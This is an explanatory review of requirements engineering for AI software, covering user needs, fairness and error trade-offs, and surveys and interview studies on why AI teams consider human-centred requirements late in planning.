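# User needs and other human-centred requirements in the early planning of AI software

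## Requirements, user needs and the usual order of an AI project

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that establishes what a system must do and for whom. It includes finding out the requirements, writing them down, checking them and updating them as circumstances change. For AI software, meaning products in which a trained model does some of the work, much depends on how well a team understands the requirements during early planning, before it commits to a problem, a dataset and a model. A team that discovers its users' real needs later may have to collect new data and train a new model, whereas a team making ordinary software could often just rewrite code.

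*SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a standard reference work on software engineering, defines a requirement as a condition or capability that a user needs to solve a problem or reach an objective. The definition also covers conditions that a contract, standard or specification imposes. Glinz (2024), in *Requirements Engineering Glossary*, describes the purpose of requirements engineering as understanding what stakeholders want and need, and reducing the risk of delivering a system that fails them. A stakeholder is anyone who influences the requirements or is affected by the system. The list of typical stakeholders in *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* includes people who stand to lose if the project succeeds.

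Elicitation is the part of this work in which engineers draw needs and constraints out of users, clients and experts. They hold interviews and workshops, but asking is rarely enough, because users may struggle to describe their tasks or leave important things unsaid. Engineers therefore also watch people at work, learn the job alongside them or show them a rough prototype. Users sometimes describe a solution instead of the problem, in which case the engineer can keep asking why something is a requirement until the answer is that, without it, the person's problem remains unsolved. It also matters whom the engineer asks. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* distinguishes the clients who pay for software, the customers who decide whether to put it into service and the users who work with it, and these can be three different groups.

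Requirements work doesn't have to finish before programming starts. In the older "waterfall" method, a team settles nearly all requirements in a first phase, while an agile team works out the requirements for each piece just before building it. One can therefore complain that AI teams ask about users too late without favouring either method or expecting a complete specification on day one.

### What the software does, and how well

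*From Models to Systems*, a chapter of *Machine Learning in Production* (MIT Press, 2025), uses the example of a start-up that sells a transcription service. A customer uploads an audio file and a speech model converts it to text. Most of what surrounds the model, including the user interface, is ordinary software.

Functional requirements state what the service does, such as accepting an audio file, marking who is speaking and letting the user edit the text. Non-functional requirements state how well it must do these things, including its speed, accuracy, safety and fairness. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* distinguishes the two by supposing a computer with infinite speed and memory that costs nothing and never fails. Any requirement the team would still have to specify for that computer is functional, and the rest are non-functional. The test is less clear-cut for trained models, because even infinite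 speed and memory would not help a model transcribe speech in an accent that was missing from its training recordings.

Some requirements can be written either as a quality or as a function. Glinz notes this about safety, and it holds for fairness too. A team could write fairness as a quality (a limit on how much worse the service may do for some speakers than for others) or as a function (the speaker can choose a dialect before uploading). Whether the requirement can be tested matters more than which form it takes. "The service treats all speakers fairly" cannot be tested as it stands, but a team could test "For none of these six accents is the share of wrong words more than two percentage points above the average" once somebody has chosen the six accents.

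*Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) describes the non-functional requirements for AI systems as now including transparency and trust alongside privacy, safety, reliability and security. Many of these are human-centred aspects, a collective name for what people need from a system and how it affects them.

In the transcription service, these requirements begin with what the user needs. A journalist wants quotations accurate enough to print and a student wants to search a lecture, so they will tolerate different mistakes. Fairness is a concern if the model mishears some accents more than others. Explanation might only mean marking the words the model was unsure of. Control concerns whether the user can correct a word, and feedback concerns whether that correction changes later transcripts. Somebody also has to plan for errors,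 such as background noise transcribed as a fluent sentence nobody spoke. Users also differ in age, language and disability. A deaf user cannot check the text against the recording, so an unmarked error may harm that user more than others.

The international standard on the subject, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because it also covers effects on people who are not users, though it notes that in practice the two terms are often synonyms. The person whose voice is on the recording, for example, may never open the product. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, takes a broader view still and lists eight guiding principles, including accountability and sustainability, which go well beyond what a designer could learn by interviewing users.

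### Starting from people, or starting from a model

User-centred design starts from people's problems. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces it to the personal computing boom of the 1980s, when engineers designed computers mainly for experts and often neglected everyone else. The ISO standard divides the work into four activities. The team specifies the context of use and then the user requirements, produces design solutions, and evaluates them with users in mind, returning to earlier steps if the evaluation shows a need. Wolters (2015), in *ISO Requirements for Human-Centred Design*, reduces the first activity to three questions: who will use the system, for what tasks, and in what environment.

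So the team asks who the users are in the first step, before there is anything to design. A transcription team working this way would spend its first weeks with, for example, court reporters or doctors. It might learn that they hardly ever read a full transcript and mostly want to find one passage quickly. That would call for a different product and perhaps a different model.

Model-led development instead begins with an existing dataset or a working model. The team trains or adapts the model, measures how often it is right, and then builds a product around it. A transcription start-up might begin with ten thousand hours of broadcast recordings and reach a good score on broadcasts it had held back for testing. It would ask who its users are only when it designed the screens or looked for buyers. By then its model would already be fitted to newsreaders' speech, regardless of who the users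 were.

In practice, some AI projects start with the model and others with the product. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and a product around it later. Another thirteen started from a product, usually one that already existed, and derived the model's requirements from it. The remaining two worked on both at once. The researchers deliberately recruited most participants from outside the big technology companies and interviewed no clients, so the even split is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but it does show that building the model first is not unusual.

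Two of the organisations illustrate the contrast. In one, an eight-person team was developing a health product for a government client. The team concentrated on training a model before building the product and had a distant relationship with the client, hearing back only when something went wrong. In the other, a small team was building a quality-control tool for a production process and hired an outside company to make the model. The team members used the tool themselves, so its users were involved from the start.

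The order affected what the requirements covered. In model-first organisations, the first model's abilities usually shaped the product's requirements, and any separate product team joined late and had little bargaining power. When the model builders gathered requirements alone, they tended to focus on what mattered for the model and neglect things like usability. One participant's customers were fairly content with the results but unhappy with how the system looked and worked.

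A project that starts from a product does not necessarily start from users. A product manager can set requirements without having met a user, and Xu, drawing on earlier studies, reports that business clients often dictate requirements in place of the people who will use the system. A workflow that begins with requirements can also overlook users. Microsoft's nine-step process for building AI software starts with requirements, before data collection and training. But as Ahmad and colleagues describe that step, the team decides which features are feasible and which models suit the given problem. A team could do this carefully without knowing who would use the result. By contrast, the AI lifecycle that Xu proposes in the 2026 handbook chapter explicitly includes defining user needs in its first stage.

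There is a technical reason why teams focus so much on the model. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?*, contrast ordinary software, where developers state the rules and translate them into code, with AI systems, which learn their behaviour from examples. Because there are no rules to write down, the data partly replaces the specification. Data scientists then end up setting high-level requirements, and the system may put data quality ahead of what stakeholders asked for. *Data Science and Software Engineering Process Models*, from the same textbook as the transcription example, points out that the well-known process models all contain loops that lead back to setting goals as well as to modelling. However, a team may not go back that far once it has a model it likes.

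The interview counts come from 2021, before products built on general-purpose language models became widespread. A team that builds on such a model has it working on the first day and may never train one. This probably makes it easier to start from the model rather than from user needs, but it also makes it easier to show users a prototype early, so the net effect is hard to guess.

### Which mistakes to accept

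Even a team that knows its users has to turn their needs into something it can measure. Suppose the transcription service highlights words it has probably got wrong, so that the user can check them. For each word, a model answers "yes" (highlight it) or "no". A false positive is a "yes" for a correct word, and a false negative is a "no" for a wrong word, which leaves the user without a warning. Here are invented counts for a transcript of 1,000 words, 50 of them wrong.

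| | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| **Word is wrong** | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| **Word is right** | 60 false positives (FP) | 890 true negatives (TN) |

Three common measures follow from such a table. *Evaluation metrics for regression & classification*, a university course page, gives them with fraud detection as the example:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 930/1,000, or 93%.
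- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "yes" answers that are right. Here it is 40/100, or 40%.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds. Here it is 40/50, or 80%.

Accuracy is the most familiar of the three but the least helpful here. A useless model that never highlighted anything would classify 950 out of 1,000 words correctly and score 95%, which is higher than the model in the table.

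The team has to choose between precision and recall. Suppose it adjusts the model to highlight only 25 words, 20 of which are wrong. Precision rises to 80%, but recall falls to 40%, and 30 errors now go unmarked. A student skimming lecture notes might prefer this version because it interrupts less. A journalist about to print a quotation would be better off with the first version, since checking 60 correct words takes a few minutes and a misquotation can do much more harm. The data can't show which version is better, because that depends on who the users are and how each kind of mistake affects them. A team that picks a measure without finding this out is still choosing between the versions.

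An overall figure can also hide differences between groups of people. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong words came from second-language speakers, and the model caught 21 of those and 19 of the other 20. Recall is still 80% overall, but it is 70% for second-language speakers and 95% for the others. The team will see this difference only if it recorded who the second-language speakers were, which is easiest to arrange before collecting the data.

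How well a system must perform also depends on its users. For any such quality, *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* describes a fail point, below which worse performance makes no further difference, and a perfection point, above which better performance brings no further benefit. For a transcript, the fail point might be where correcting the text takes longer than typing it from scratch. The guide adds that the figure a client writes into the requirements is usually arbitrary. Sometimes it is also unachievable. One participant in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* described a project manager who "wanted to claim that we have no false positives". The only sure way to avoid false positives is to never predict a positive, which reduces recall to zero. This is one reason to have data scientists present when a team discusses what users need.

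### Tools for asking earlier

Researchers and companies have produced aids meant to raise such questions earlier, and some come closer than others to a written requirement. Xu describes levels that run from broad goals through principles and guidelines to requirements specific enough to measure. For the transcription service, "keep people in control" would be a principle, "make it easy to correct the system" a guideline, and "the user can replace any word without leaving the transcript" a requirement.

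A guideline is a short piece of advice on how an AI product should behave towards its users. Google's People + AI Guidebook is a well-known collection of guidelines. A checklist is a list of items or questions that a team works through at a set point in a project. A requirements catalogue is a table of questions whose answers become the written requirements. The catalogue in the RE4HCAI framework has six groups of questions: what users need, what the model requires, what data to collect, how users can give feedback and stay in control, how well they can understand and trust the system, and how to handle its errors. A concept-selection toolkit helps a team think up several possible AI products and choose among them before building any.

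The case for all these aids rests on the claim, which Xu states directly, that many human-centred activities start too late, after the team has made the critical technical decisions. The evidence needs to show whether user needs, fairness and other human-centred requirements are really missing from early planning, or whether teams deal with them under other names, or later but still in time. It also needs to show whether teams that use one of the tools then plan or build anything different.

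## What surveys and literature reviews show is left out

*Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked AI teams what they specify, including human-centred requirements, but only 29 people completed it. Larger surveys have covered requirements for machine learning in general, with a few questions relevant to users or fairness.

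### A questionnaire with 29 complete answers

Ahmad and colleagues started from the advice that Google, Microsoft and Apple give to developers of AI products. They added the Machine Learning Canvas, a planning template for machine-learning projects, and 12 research papers. They sorted this advice into the six areas that the RE4HCAI catalogue later used, from user needs to errors and failure, and turned it into a list of short items that respondents could tick.

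The researchers sent the questionnaire to professional contacts, asked them to pass it on, and advertised it on LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit. Sixty-five people consented to take part. Twelve got no further than the consent question, 24 stopped partway and 29 finished. Sixteen of the 29 gave "researcher" as a role, although 12 of those also had another role. Only three had worked in a requirements role. Education was by far the most common field in which they had applied AI, so the sample probably leans towards universities.

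One question concerned the types of requirements that respondents work with when they develop AI software. They could choose more than one.

| Type of requirement | Respondents (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Functional, for the AI part | 21 |
| Functional, for the rest of the software | 16 |
| Data | 15 |
| Non-functional, for the rest of the software | 8 |
| Non-functional, for the AI part | 7 |
| User experience and interface | 7 |
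| Ethical | 6 |
| None specified | 3 |

Most of the 29 respondents specified what the AI part should do and about half specified data requirements, but only seven specified requirements for user experience and six for ethics. These figures would be rough even if the respondents had been a random sample of practitioners, because six out of 29 is compatible with a true share between about 10% and 38%.

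The categories also overlap. A transcription team that wrote "the user can replace any word without leaving the transcript" could reasonably count this as a functional requirement and leave the user experience box empty. The low counts therefore show that few respondents treated user experience or ethics as a separate kind of requirement, though their plans may have included some of these requirements under another name.

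The items in the six areas are more specific, so they should help here. Twenty-one people ticked identifying data sources, more than any other item. Twenty ticked understanding what users expect from the system, 16 identifying users' needs, 12 checking whether AI is a feasible solution, and 10 reducing bias in the selection of data. Nineteen ticked explaining to users how the system uses their information, compared with 10 who ticked explaining the system's limitations.

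The ticks are hard to interpret because respondents could select any item that they thought "should be or are addressed" in requirements work. A tick might mean that the respondent's team addresses the item or that the respondent thinks teams should. Ahmad and colleagues read the ticks both ways. They infer from the 12 ticks for feasibility that only 40% of participants considered whether AI was feasible before using it, which is a claim about practice. Elsewhere they treat ticks as votes on what requirements work should include.

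The respondents seem to have been just as inconsistent. In each area, they could answer that their projects specified nothing of that kind at the requirements stage. Three people had already said they specify no requirements at all when building AI, so one would expect at least three to choose this answer in every area. Only two chose it for user needs, and nobody chose it for data needs. Presumably some of those three were describing what a project should do, or had different projects in mind.

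Those two answers are the survey's most direct evidence on whether teams leave user needs out. The other 27 of the 29 respondents work on projects that count as considering user needs, which suggests little neglect, but a project needed only one item from the list to count. One of the items was identifying why the system is needed, which a manager could do without meeting a user. More people said that their projects left out feedback and user control (six), explainability and trust (four) and errors (four). The order is plausible, but the counts differ by only a few people.

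Ahmad and colleagues conclude that all the items belong in requirements work because at least one participant ticked each of them. This doesn't follow, since when 29 people tick boxes on a long list, somebody will tick almost any item, even a useless one. Ahmad and colleagues also write that most participants agreed that all the human-centred aspects should be addressed. That is defensible for the six broad areas, since for each area at least 23 people did not opt out, but it is wrong for the individual items, because 19 of the 29 left reducing bias unticked.

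Comparisons between items are more reliable. Twice as many respondents ticked identifying data sources as ticked reducing bias in the data. If they were reporting practice, most of their projects did not deal with bias when selecting data, and if they were giving opinions, most did not think of it as requirements work. People who finish a questionnaire on human-centred AI probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do, so the low counts for bias and ethics are harder to dismiss than the high counts for user needs.

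### Larger surveys of machine-learning projects

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) had a much larger sample. Between January and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the researchers collected 276 responses and analysed the 188 complete ones, which came from 25 countries. Most respondents were data scientists, followed by project leaders and developers. The researchers recruited respondents through their partner companies and social media, so this sample was not random either, and most answers came from the researchers' own countries, such as Brazil, Turkey and Germany.

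When asked who deals with requirements in machine-learning projects, 56% of survey respondents named project leaders and 55% data scientists, while only 11% named requirements engineers. This fits the earlier observation that data scientists end up setting high-level requirements. To find out what people need, 56% reported using interviews, 44% prototypes and 37% observation. Respondents were not asked whether they interviewed and observed users or only clients.

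Alves and colleagues also asked which non-functional requirements play a major role. Data quality came first (70%), followed by model reliability (43%), system performance (41%) and explainability (38%). Usability was chosen by 30%, and 11% said that their projects did not consider non-functional requirements. As in the smaller survey, data got more attention than the user's experience. A requirement can exist without playing a major role, however, so the result doesn't show that 70% of projects ignored usability.

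Alves and colleagues report margins of error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is too small for 170 answers; the usual margin for a random sample of that size is about seven points. With the wider margin, the gap between data quality and usability remains, but some smaller differences disappear. For example, they describe notebooks (documents that mix code, results and text) as the dominant way teams record requirements, but 37% of respondents used notebooks and 36% used user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants to do. So over a third of respondents used a format that at least mentions a user, while 17% said that requirements were not documented at all.

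The clearest figure on fairness comes from a second paper on the same 188 people, *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024). After release, about 63% of respondents monitored their models' inputs and outputs, 28% monitored how interpretable the outputs were, and 13% monitored fairness. These figures describe the end of a project, so they are only indirect evidence about planning. But a team that had set a limit on how much worse its product may work for some groups would have to measure this after release to know whether the product still met the limit, so it seems unlikely that many of the other 87% had set one.

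Other results suggest that teams don't simply rush past planning. Respondents rated understanding the problem and its requirements as both the most relevant and the most complex of seven project phases. On average they put about 17% of their effort into it, slightly less than into preparing data and slightly more than into creating the model. The difficulties they mentioned included unclear goals and customers who were hard to reach, and Alves and colleagues point out that conventional software projects have comparable problems. Part of what looks like a failing of AI teams may therefore be common to software teams in general, but the survey can't show how much because it had no comparison group of conventional projects.

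Two older surveys, both summarised by Kalinowski and colleagues, provide less information about what is left out because they focused on the difficulties of machine-learning projects and how these projects differ from ordinary ones. Ishikawa and Yoshioka surveyed 278 people in Japan who had worked on machine learning, and reported in 2019 that existing methods seemed especially immature for testing software and for making decisions with customers. Also in 2019, Wan and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and then asked 342 others whether they agreed with statements about the differences. Requirements work was among the activities that differed.

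Interviewers can ask the missing question of whom teams consult, though usually of far fewer people. For *A Qualitative Study on Requirements Engineering Practices in an Artificial Intelligence Unit*, Martins, Kudo and Bulcão-Neto interviewed ten coordinators at an AI research centre in Goiás, Brazil, between June and December 2023. Together, the coordinators led 21 projects in fields such as health, industry and agribusiness. All ten said they elicited requirements. When asked about stakeholders, four said they consulted clients, two users and one a domain expert. These numbers may be too low, because the paper's overview lists meetings with clients for seven of the ten, and coordinators may also have failed to mention users.

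The same overview lists the non-functional requirements in each coordinator's projects: accuracy or model quality for four coordinators, usability for two, and fairness and explainability for none. Three coordinators judged a project's progress by the accuracy of its model. These findings come from one research centre, where many projects were still some way from a finished product. Martins and colleagues also describe Silva and Canedo's 2022 survey of 22 Brazilian chatbot professionals, most of whom believed that projects neglect non-functional requirements and the requirements process as a whole.

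In all of these studies, people describe their own projects and nobody checks the descriptions against project documents. Respondents may forget a discussion that never led to a written requirement, or claim good practice because it sounds right. An answer about a "typical" project also combines several projects. Self-report is reasonably good evidence of what practitioners regard as requirements and which ones they consider important. It is weaker evidence of how often teams consult users, and it provides very little evidence of when they discuss requirements. Alves and colleagues did not ask when a team first discussed usability or explainability, so teams that raised them in the first week could have given the same answers as teams that raised them after training the model.

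### Teams that build on language models

Most of these answers predate the wide use of general-purpose language models, and work from 2025 and 2026 only partly updates them. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full update in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*. They interviewed 36 practitioners who build agents, which are software systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks for a user. Twenty-six were developers and five were product owners or managers. About half worked for companies or consultancies that serve outside clients.

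According to these interviews, teams repeatedly scope the need, build the agent, observe how it behaves and revise its requirements. A requirement that began as a fixed specification gradually becomes criteria for judging the agent's behaviour. Scoping the need comes first, which is some evidence that such teams think about purpose from the start. But the need might be a client's rather than a user's, and a team could revise its requirements many times without showing the agent to anyone outside the team.

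The study by Cannavale and colleagues cannot show how many teams skip the first step, because it recruited only people who had taken part in eliciting or analysing requirements. That is sensible for a study of how people do this work, but it leaves out the teams that would count as evidence of neglect. In October 2026, Cannavale and colleagues still described the way teams engineer requirements for agents as "empirically uncharted".

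Two literature reviews support that description. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) covers requirements studies on subjects such as health care and food-safety law classification, and judges their methods too domain-specific to apply generally. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes a study that interviewed six employees about trust, their earlier use of AI and what they needed from it in human resources. It also describes Yuma, a tool that helps users clarify specifications, whose developers left user studies for later. Neither review gives a figure comparable to the 30% for usability or the 13% for fairness. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (2026) reports a questionnaire, but it concerns how requirements practitioners use generative AI in their own work.

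### What researchers have studied

The other common evidence of neglect is a shortage of research. In their 2022 mapping study, Ahmad and colleagues searched for work on requirements for AI systems published between 2010 and mid-2021. They kept 43 studies from 2,787 search results and the references they followed up. Data requirements received the most attention, and the most common application was autonomous systems, including self-driving vehicles. Ahmad and colleagues found no empirical work on ethics or trust and little on explainability. By their count, only two of the 43 studies focused on human-centred aspects, one on a social robot for elderly people and the other on explanations for the feedback an AI system gives its users.

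The count of two depends heavily on the definition of a human-centred aspect. In the later survey paper, largely the same researchers counted three studies, and only the robot study appears to be in both counts. The 43 studies also include workshops with 12 care workers about an app for people with dementia, and interviews about a navigation system for people with impaired vision. These belong in the total too if disability counts as a human-centred aspect. It is fair to say that the literature up to 2021 contains few such studies, but giving the number as two is too exact.

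For most databases, the search required abstracts to contain both an AI term and a phrase such as "requirements elicitation" or "functional requirements". It would also have missed designers' studies of what people want from an AI product if the abstracts didn't use the vocabulary of requirements engineering.

A count of papers is a poor guide to what teams do, as the survey by Ahmad and colleagues illustrates. None of their 29 respondents had worked on automated vehicles, the subject studied most in the research literature. Their most common fields were education, government and defence, which none of the studies in the literature had addressed. If researchers and practitioners work on such different things, a topic missing from the journals may still appear in companies' plans. The count does show how little tested advice was available to teams.

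Habiba and colleagues extended the search to July 2023 and included 126 studies. They list the gap between machine-learning engineers and end-users among the most prevalent challenges, together with explainability and the difficulty of specifying requirements. Prevalence here is how often research papers mention a challenge, so the result is closer to a summary of expert opinion than to a measurement of projects. It does suggest that many researchers in the field share the concern.

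The shortage of tests in human-centred requirements work extends beyond AI. In *Two Integration Pathways in Human-Centered Requirements Engineering*, Benzarti, Darif and colleagues (2026) mapped 56 studies that proposed human-centred approaches for software of any kind, the earliest from 1993. Thirty-four of the approaches involved users. About half the studies concentrated on elicitation, and Benzarti and colleagues argue that what teams learn from users often fails to carry over into the specification and later checks. Another possible explanation for thin written requirements, then, is that a team asked its users early on but left their answers out of the document.

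Only 22 of the 56 studies evaluated their approach, mostly through case studies, and only six compared it with a traditional method that leaves human aspects out. The reported results are favourable. In one of the six, a process that looked at social and organisational factors produced 23% new or changed requirements in one project and 17% in another. In a second, a team that combined design thinking with Scrum, a common agile method, reported complete user satisfaction. The first result is more useful because it suggests that asking about people can change what a team plans to build, although the changed requirements are not necessarily better. Studies also had to propose an approach to be included, so in most cases the researchers were probably evaluating their own methods.

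## Why teams put these questions off: interviews and workplace studies

Surveys can show that few teams monitor fairness or specify user experience, but to find out why, researchers have to observe teams at work or interview their members at length. The causes they have found fall into three groups. Sometimes nobody knew to ask (ignorance). Sometimes the people who would have asked were not involved when the team made the decision (organisation). And sometimes people did ask, but the company gave them no time, credit or authority to act on the answer (incentive). A checklist or requirements catalogue supplies questions, so it mainly helps with ignorance.

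Most of this evidence comes from interview studies of 19 to 45 people each. The interviewees volunteered, often after a colleague had recommended them, and like the survey respondents, they described their own projects from memory. Several samples also overrepresent large technology companies. Studies like these can establish that a cause exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

### How a business goal turns into a number

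In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) largely avoid relying on people's memories, because one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company between June and November 2017. This fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. They wanted to observe problem formulation, the work of turning a practical goal into something a model can predict, as it happens.

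The project they describe took place at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. It collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. But colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Eventually they agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to finance them.

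Then the data scientists discovered that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, which left too little data to train a model. The business team turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Market analysis and some word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan. The analysts therefore proposed a single cut-off at 500, which also spared the data scientist from reconciling most of the ranges. The model now had to predict whether a person's score was above 500, but for people near the cut-off it did little better than chance. The team decided against paying for more data, and two months later the project stopped.

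Each step was reasonable, but together they changed what the product would have done to borrowers. Nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching version, but under the cut-off, people who scored below 500 might never have reached one, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas point out that nobody on the project explicitly debated this change, which resulted from the available data, the cost of buying more and the type of algorithm. They don't argue that matching was fairer, since it would have reproduced whatever biases the dealers already had, while the cut-off might have sent them people they usually overlooked.

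Ignorance explains part of this episode. The teams talked at length about what made a lead good, but they meant good for the dealers, who were the paying customers. Somebody could easily have asked what would happen to a person with a score of 490, but only once there was a cut-off, and there was none at the first meeting. A team that had worked through a list of questions that day would have approved a different product from the one it later tried to build. So questions about the people affected need to come up again whenever the target changes.

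Passi and Barocas chose this one project at one company because the negotiation was especially visible, but they saw similar dynamics in other projects there.

### Broad aims that nobody can check

Sometimes a team does state a human-centred aim, but so broadly that it has no effect on the work. In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) report interviewing 21 people at a national science agency between February and April 2021. They gave each participant a summary of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles beforehand, but the interviews still covered the principles unevenly. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and privacy and security in 17, but fairness came up in only ten. Human-centred values, which in the Australian list means human rights, diversity and people's autonomy, came up in three.

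Lu and colleagues conclude that teams either omitted requirements for responsible AI or stated them as high-level objectives that nobody could verify. One interviewee described how a leader might pitch a project that used machine learning to forecast the yield of a species of grass. The pitch included the environmental benefit, and the interviewee said it felt good to work on such things, but the benefit remained a reason for doing the project and never became a system requirement. A verifiable requirement might have named the decision a farmer would base on the forecast and how large an error would be acceptable for that decision.

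Teams also tended to assess ethical risk only once. One team completed a lengthy privacy assessment and added a way for people to mark things they did not want visible. Lu and colleagues approve of the effort but call the approach "done-once-and-forget", which works poorly for a system that keeps learning from new data. When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other instead of asking the people affected to weigh them.

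Another interviewee had a better experience with a tool that predicted patients' risks. Users were invited to the initial meeting, so they could raise their own questions. They wanted to look at the interface and see a few patients' risk profiles, and did not ask how accurate the algorithm was. The same interviewee reported sometimes choosing a model that was slightly less accurate but easier to explain.

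All 21 interviewees worked for one organisation, and most did research. Lu and colleagues believe that their findings apply to most teams that develop AI systems. That is a broad claim from this sample, because research projects can go for years without customers pressing them to define their benefits. A later study from Gothenburg gives the conclusion some support. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) combines seven interviews with a survey of 51 practitioners, and also finds that teams fail to build ethical decisions into the development process. It adds that the ethical issues largely mirror those in other software, so AI teams may be no more careless than other software teams.

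### Who is in the room

In ordinary software, a designer finds out what users need, specifies what the product should look like and do, and hands the specification to engineers. This works because each side can ignore most of the other's details. In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) argue that this approach fails for AI products, using a to-do list as an example. If people type in their own tasks, the designer can specify everything. But if the software picks tasks out of their emails, somebody has to decide whose emails go into the training data and what counts as a task. Although these look like engineering decisions, they determine much of what the user will experience.

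Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed 21 people at 14 organisations, including designers, AI engineers, data scientists and managers. Thirteen of the 21 worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. In many large organisations, a research group developed a new capability first and then looked for a product that could use it. Designers joined at that point. One AI team had already built a detailed scheme for tagging media content when it asked a designer to find a place for the tags in a voice assistant. The tags meant little to users and did not fit the product's existing wording, so the team faced extensive rework and had to retrain the model. On another project, designers found they had not been invited to the session where experts labelled the training data, and one said they had to invite themselves.

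Engineers and managers gave their own reasons for the delay. One manager agreed that a product needs a human need behind it, but thought it absurd to tell researchers to stop work until somebody had found one. A research engineer said that designers complain about joining too late, but say they are busy when engineers approach them early. Collecting data from real users required a formal study and reviews, so engineers often began with data from their own colleagues. Having designers start first also caused problems. One AI engineer who was given a finished design document to implement considered it "garbage" because it took no account of how such a system has to be built.

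Data scientists can be just as cut off from the product. According to *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, they often receive some data and the goal of predicting something accurately, with no further context. One team was unsure which domain its model was meant for, so it couldn't tell which data was relevant. At another organisation, the model team and the product team had assumed different inputs and only noticed late. Even shared words caused trouble, since data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean speed.

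Teams that work like this can easily overlook fairness. Only two of the 45 participants in that study, both from model teams, reported receiving any fairness requirements, while nine others said that fairness was not a concern for them yet. Without such requirements, model teams usually did not feel responsible for testing fairness. A data scientist might therefore not compare error rates between groups, even if they knew how.

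Some of the people whom Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed got around the division of labour between designers and engineers by sharing rough working material, such as raw user comments, storyboards or spreadsheets of model outputs, instead of finished specifications. Subramonyam and colleagues call these "leaky abstractions" because they reveal details that each side would normally hide from the other. One designer wanted a food app to explain its restaurant recommendations. The data scientist wrote out the model's equations and explained how it weighed past orders against other signals, and together they worked out what they still needed to learn from users. In another team, a designer asked for a system that recognised ten facial expressions. The engineer built a rough version, found that three of the ten would never work well, and offered two others that worked.

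Neither side in these teams fixed its specification early. This is a reason to avoid committing early, though not to avoid planning early. The food app's designer could still influence what the model explained because nobody had declared the model finished. How much this improves products is unclear. Subramonyam and colleagues describe these teams as successful, but they did not compare the teams' products with others, and they only suspect that the practice would help with fairness.

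### What the company rewards

Teams may put these questions off even when a member knows what to ask and has a job that involves asking. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. All of them did some work on responsible AI, so their difficulties had little to do with their own ignorance. Eleven did this work in their own time, outside their official job, and 14 worked on it alone. When one of them raised fairness with colleagues, the usual response was "Whose job is this?"

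Volunteers had trouble fitting responsible-AI work into their performance reviews. Product teams had short deadlines, and companies judged them by figures such as clicks and new users, which don't measure prevented harm. One data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical problems but could not communicate them, because "more senior people are making the decisions". In several companies, management created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release. Otherwise companies acted mainly in response to bad press or legal requirements. Some interviewees had learned to exploit this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

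These people would have learned little from a list of questions. When Rakova and colleagues later presented early results at a workshop, several groups proposed that a company should first ask whether an AI system is appropriate at all. The groups added that someone must have the power to stop the project if it isn't.

The sample probably makes companies look worse than they are. People who struggle to get support for their work will stress the lack of it, and an executive who turned down their requests might describe what happened differently. Twenty-one of the 26 participants worked in the United States, so the findings may not apply in places with different laws.

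Privacy offers a comparison that doesn't depend on how these 26 people felt about their employers. A third of the participants in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* mentioned requirements for privacy or data security, while two mentioned fairness. The law or the owner of the data had typically imposed the privacy and security requirements. Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed an engineer who has to meet with a reviewer before collecting any data, explain what the team wants to collect and why, and discuss whether all of it is necessary. The team answers these ordinary checklist questions early because it cannot collect the data otherwise.

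So a list of questions can also change incentives, if somebody can hold up the project until the team has answered them. The comparison isn't perfect, because a rule about which data to collect is probably easier to write than one about fair treatment. Even so, fairness had received so much public attention by 2021 that the gap between 15 people and two is hard to explain by ignorance alone.

### When a working model exists on the first day

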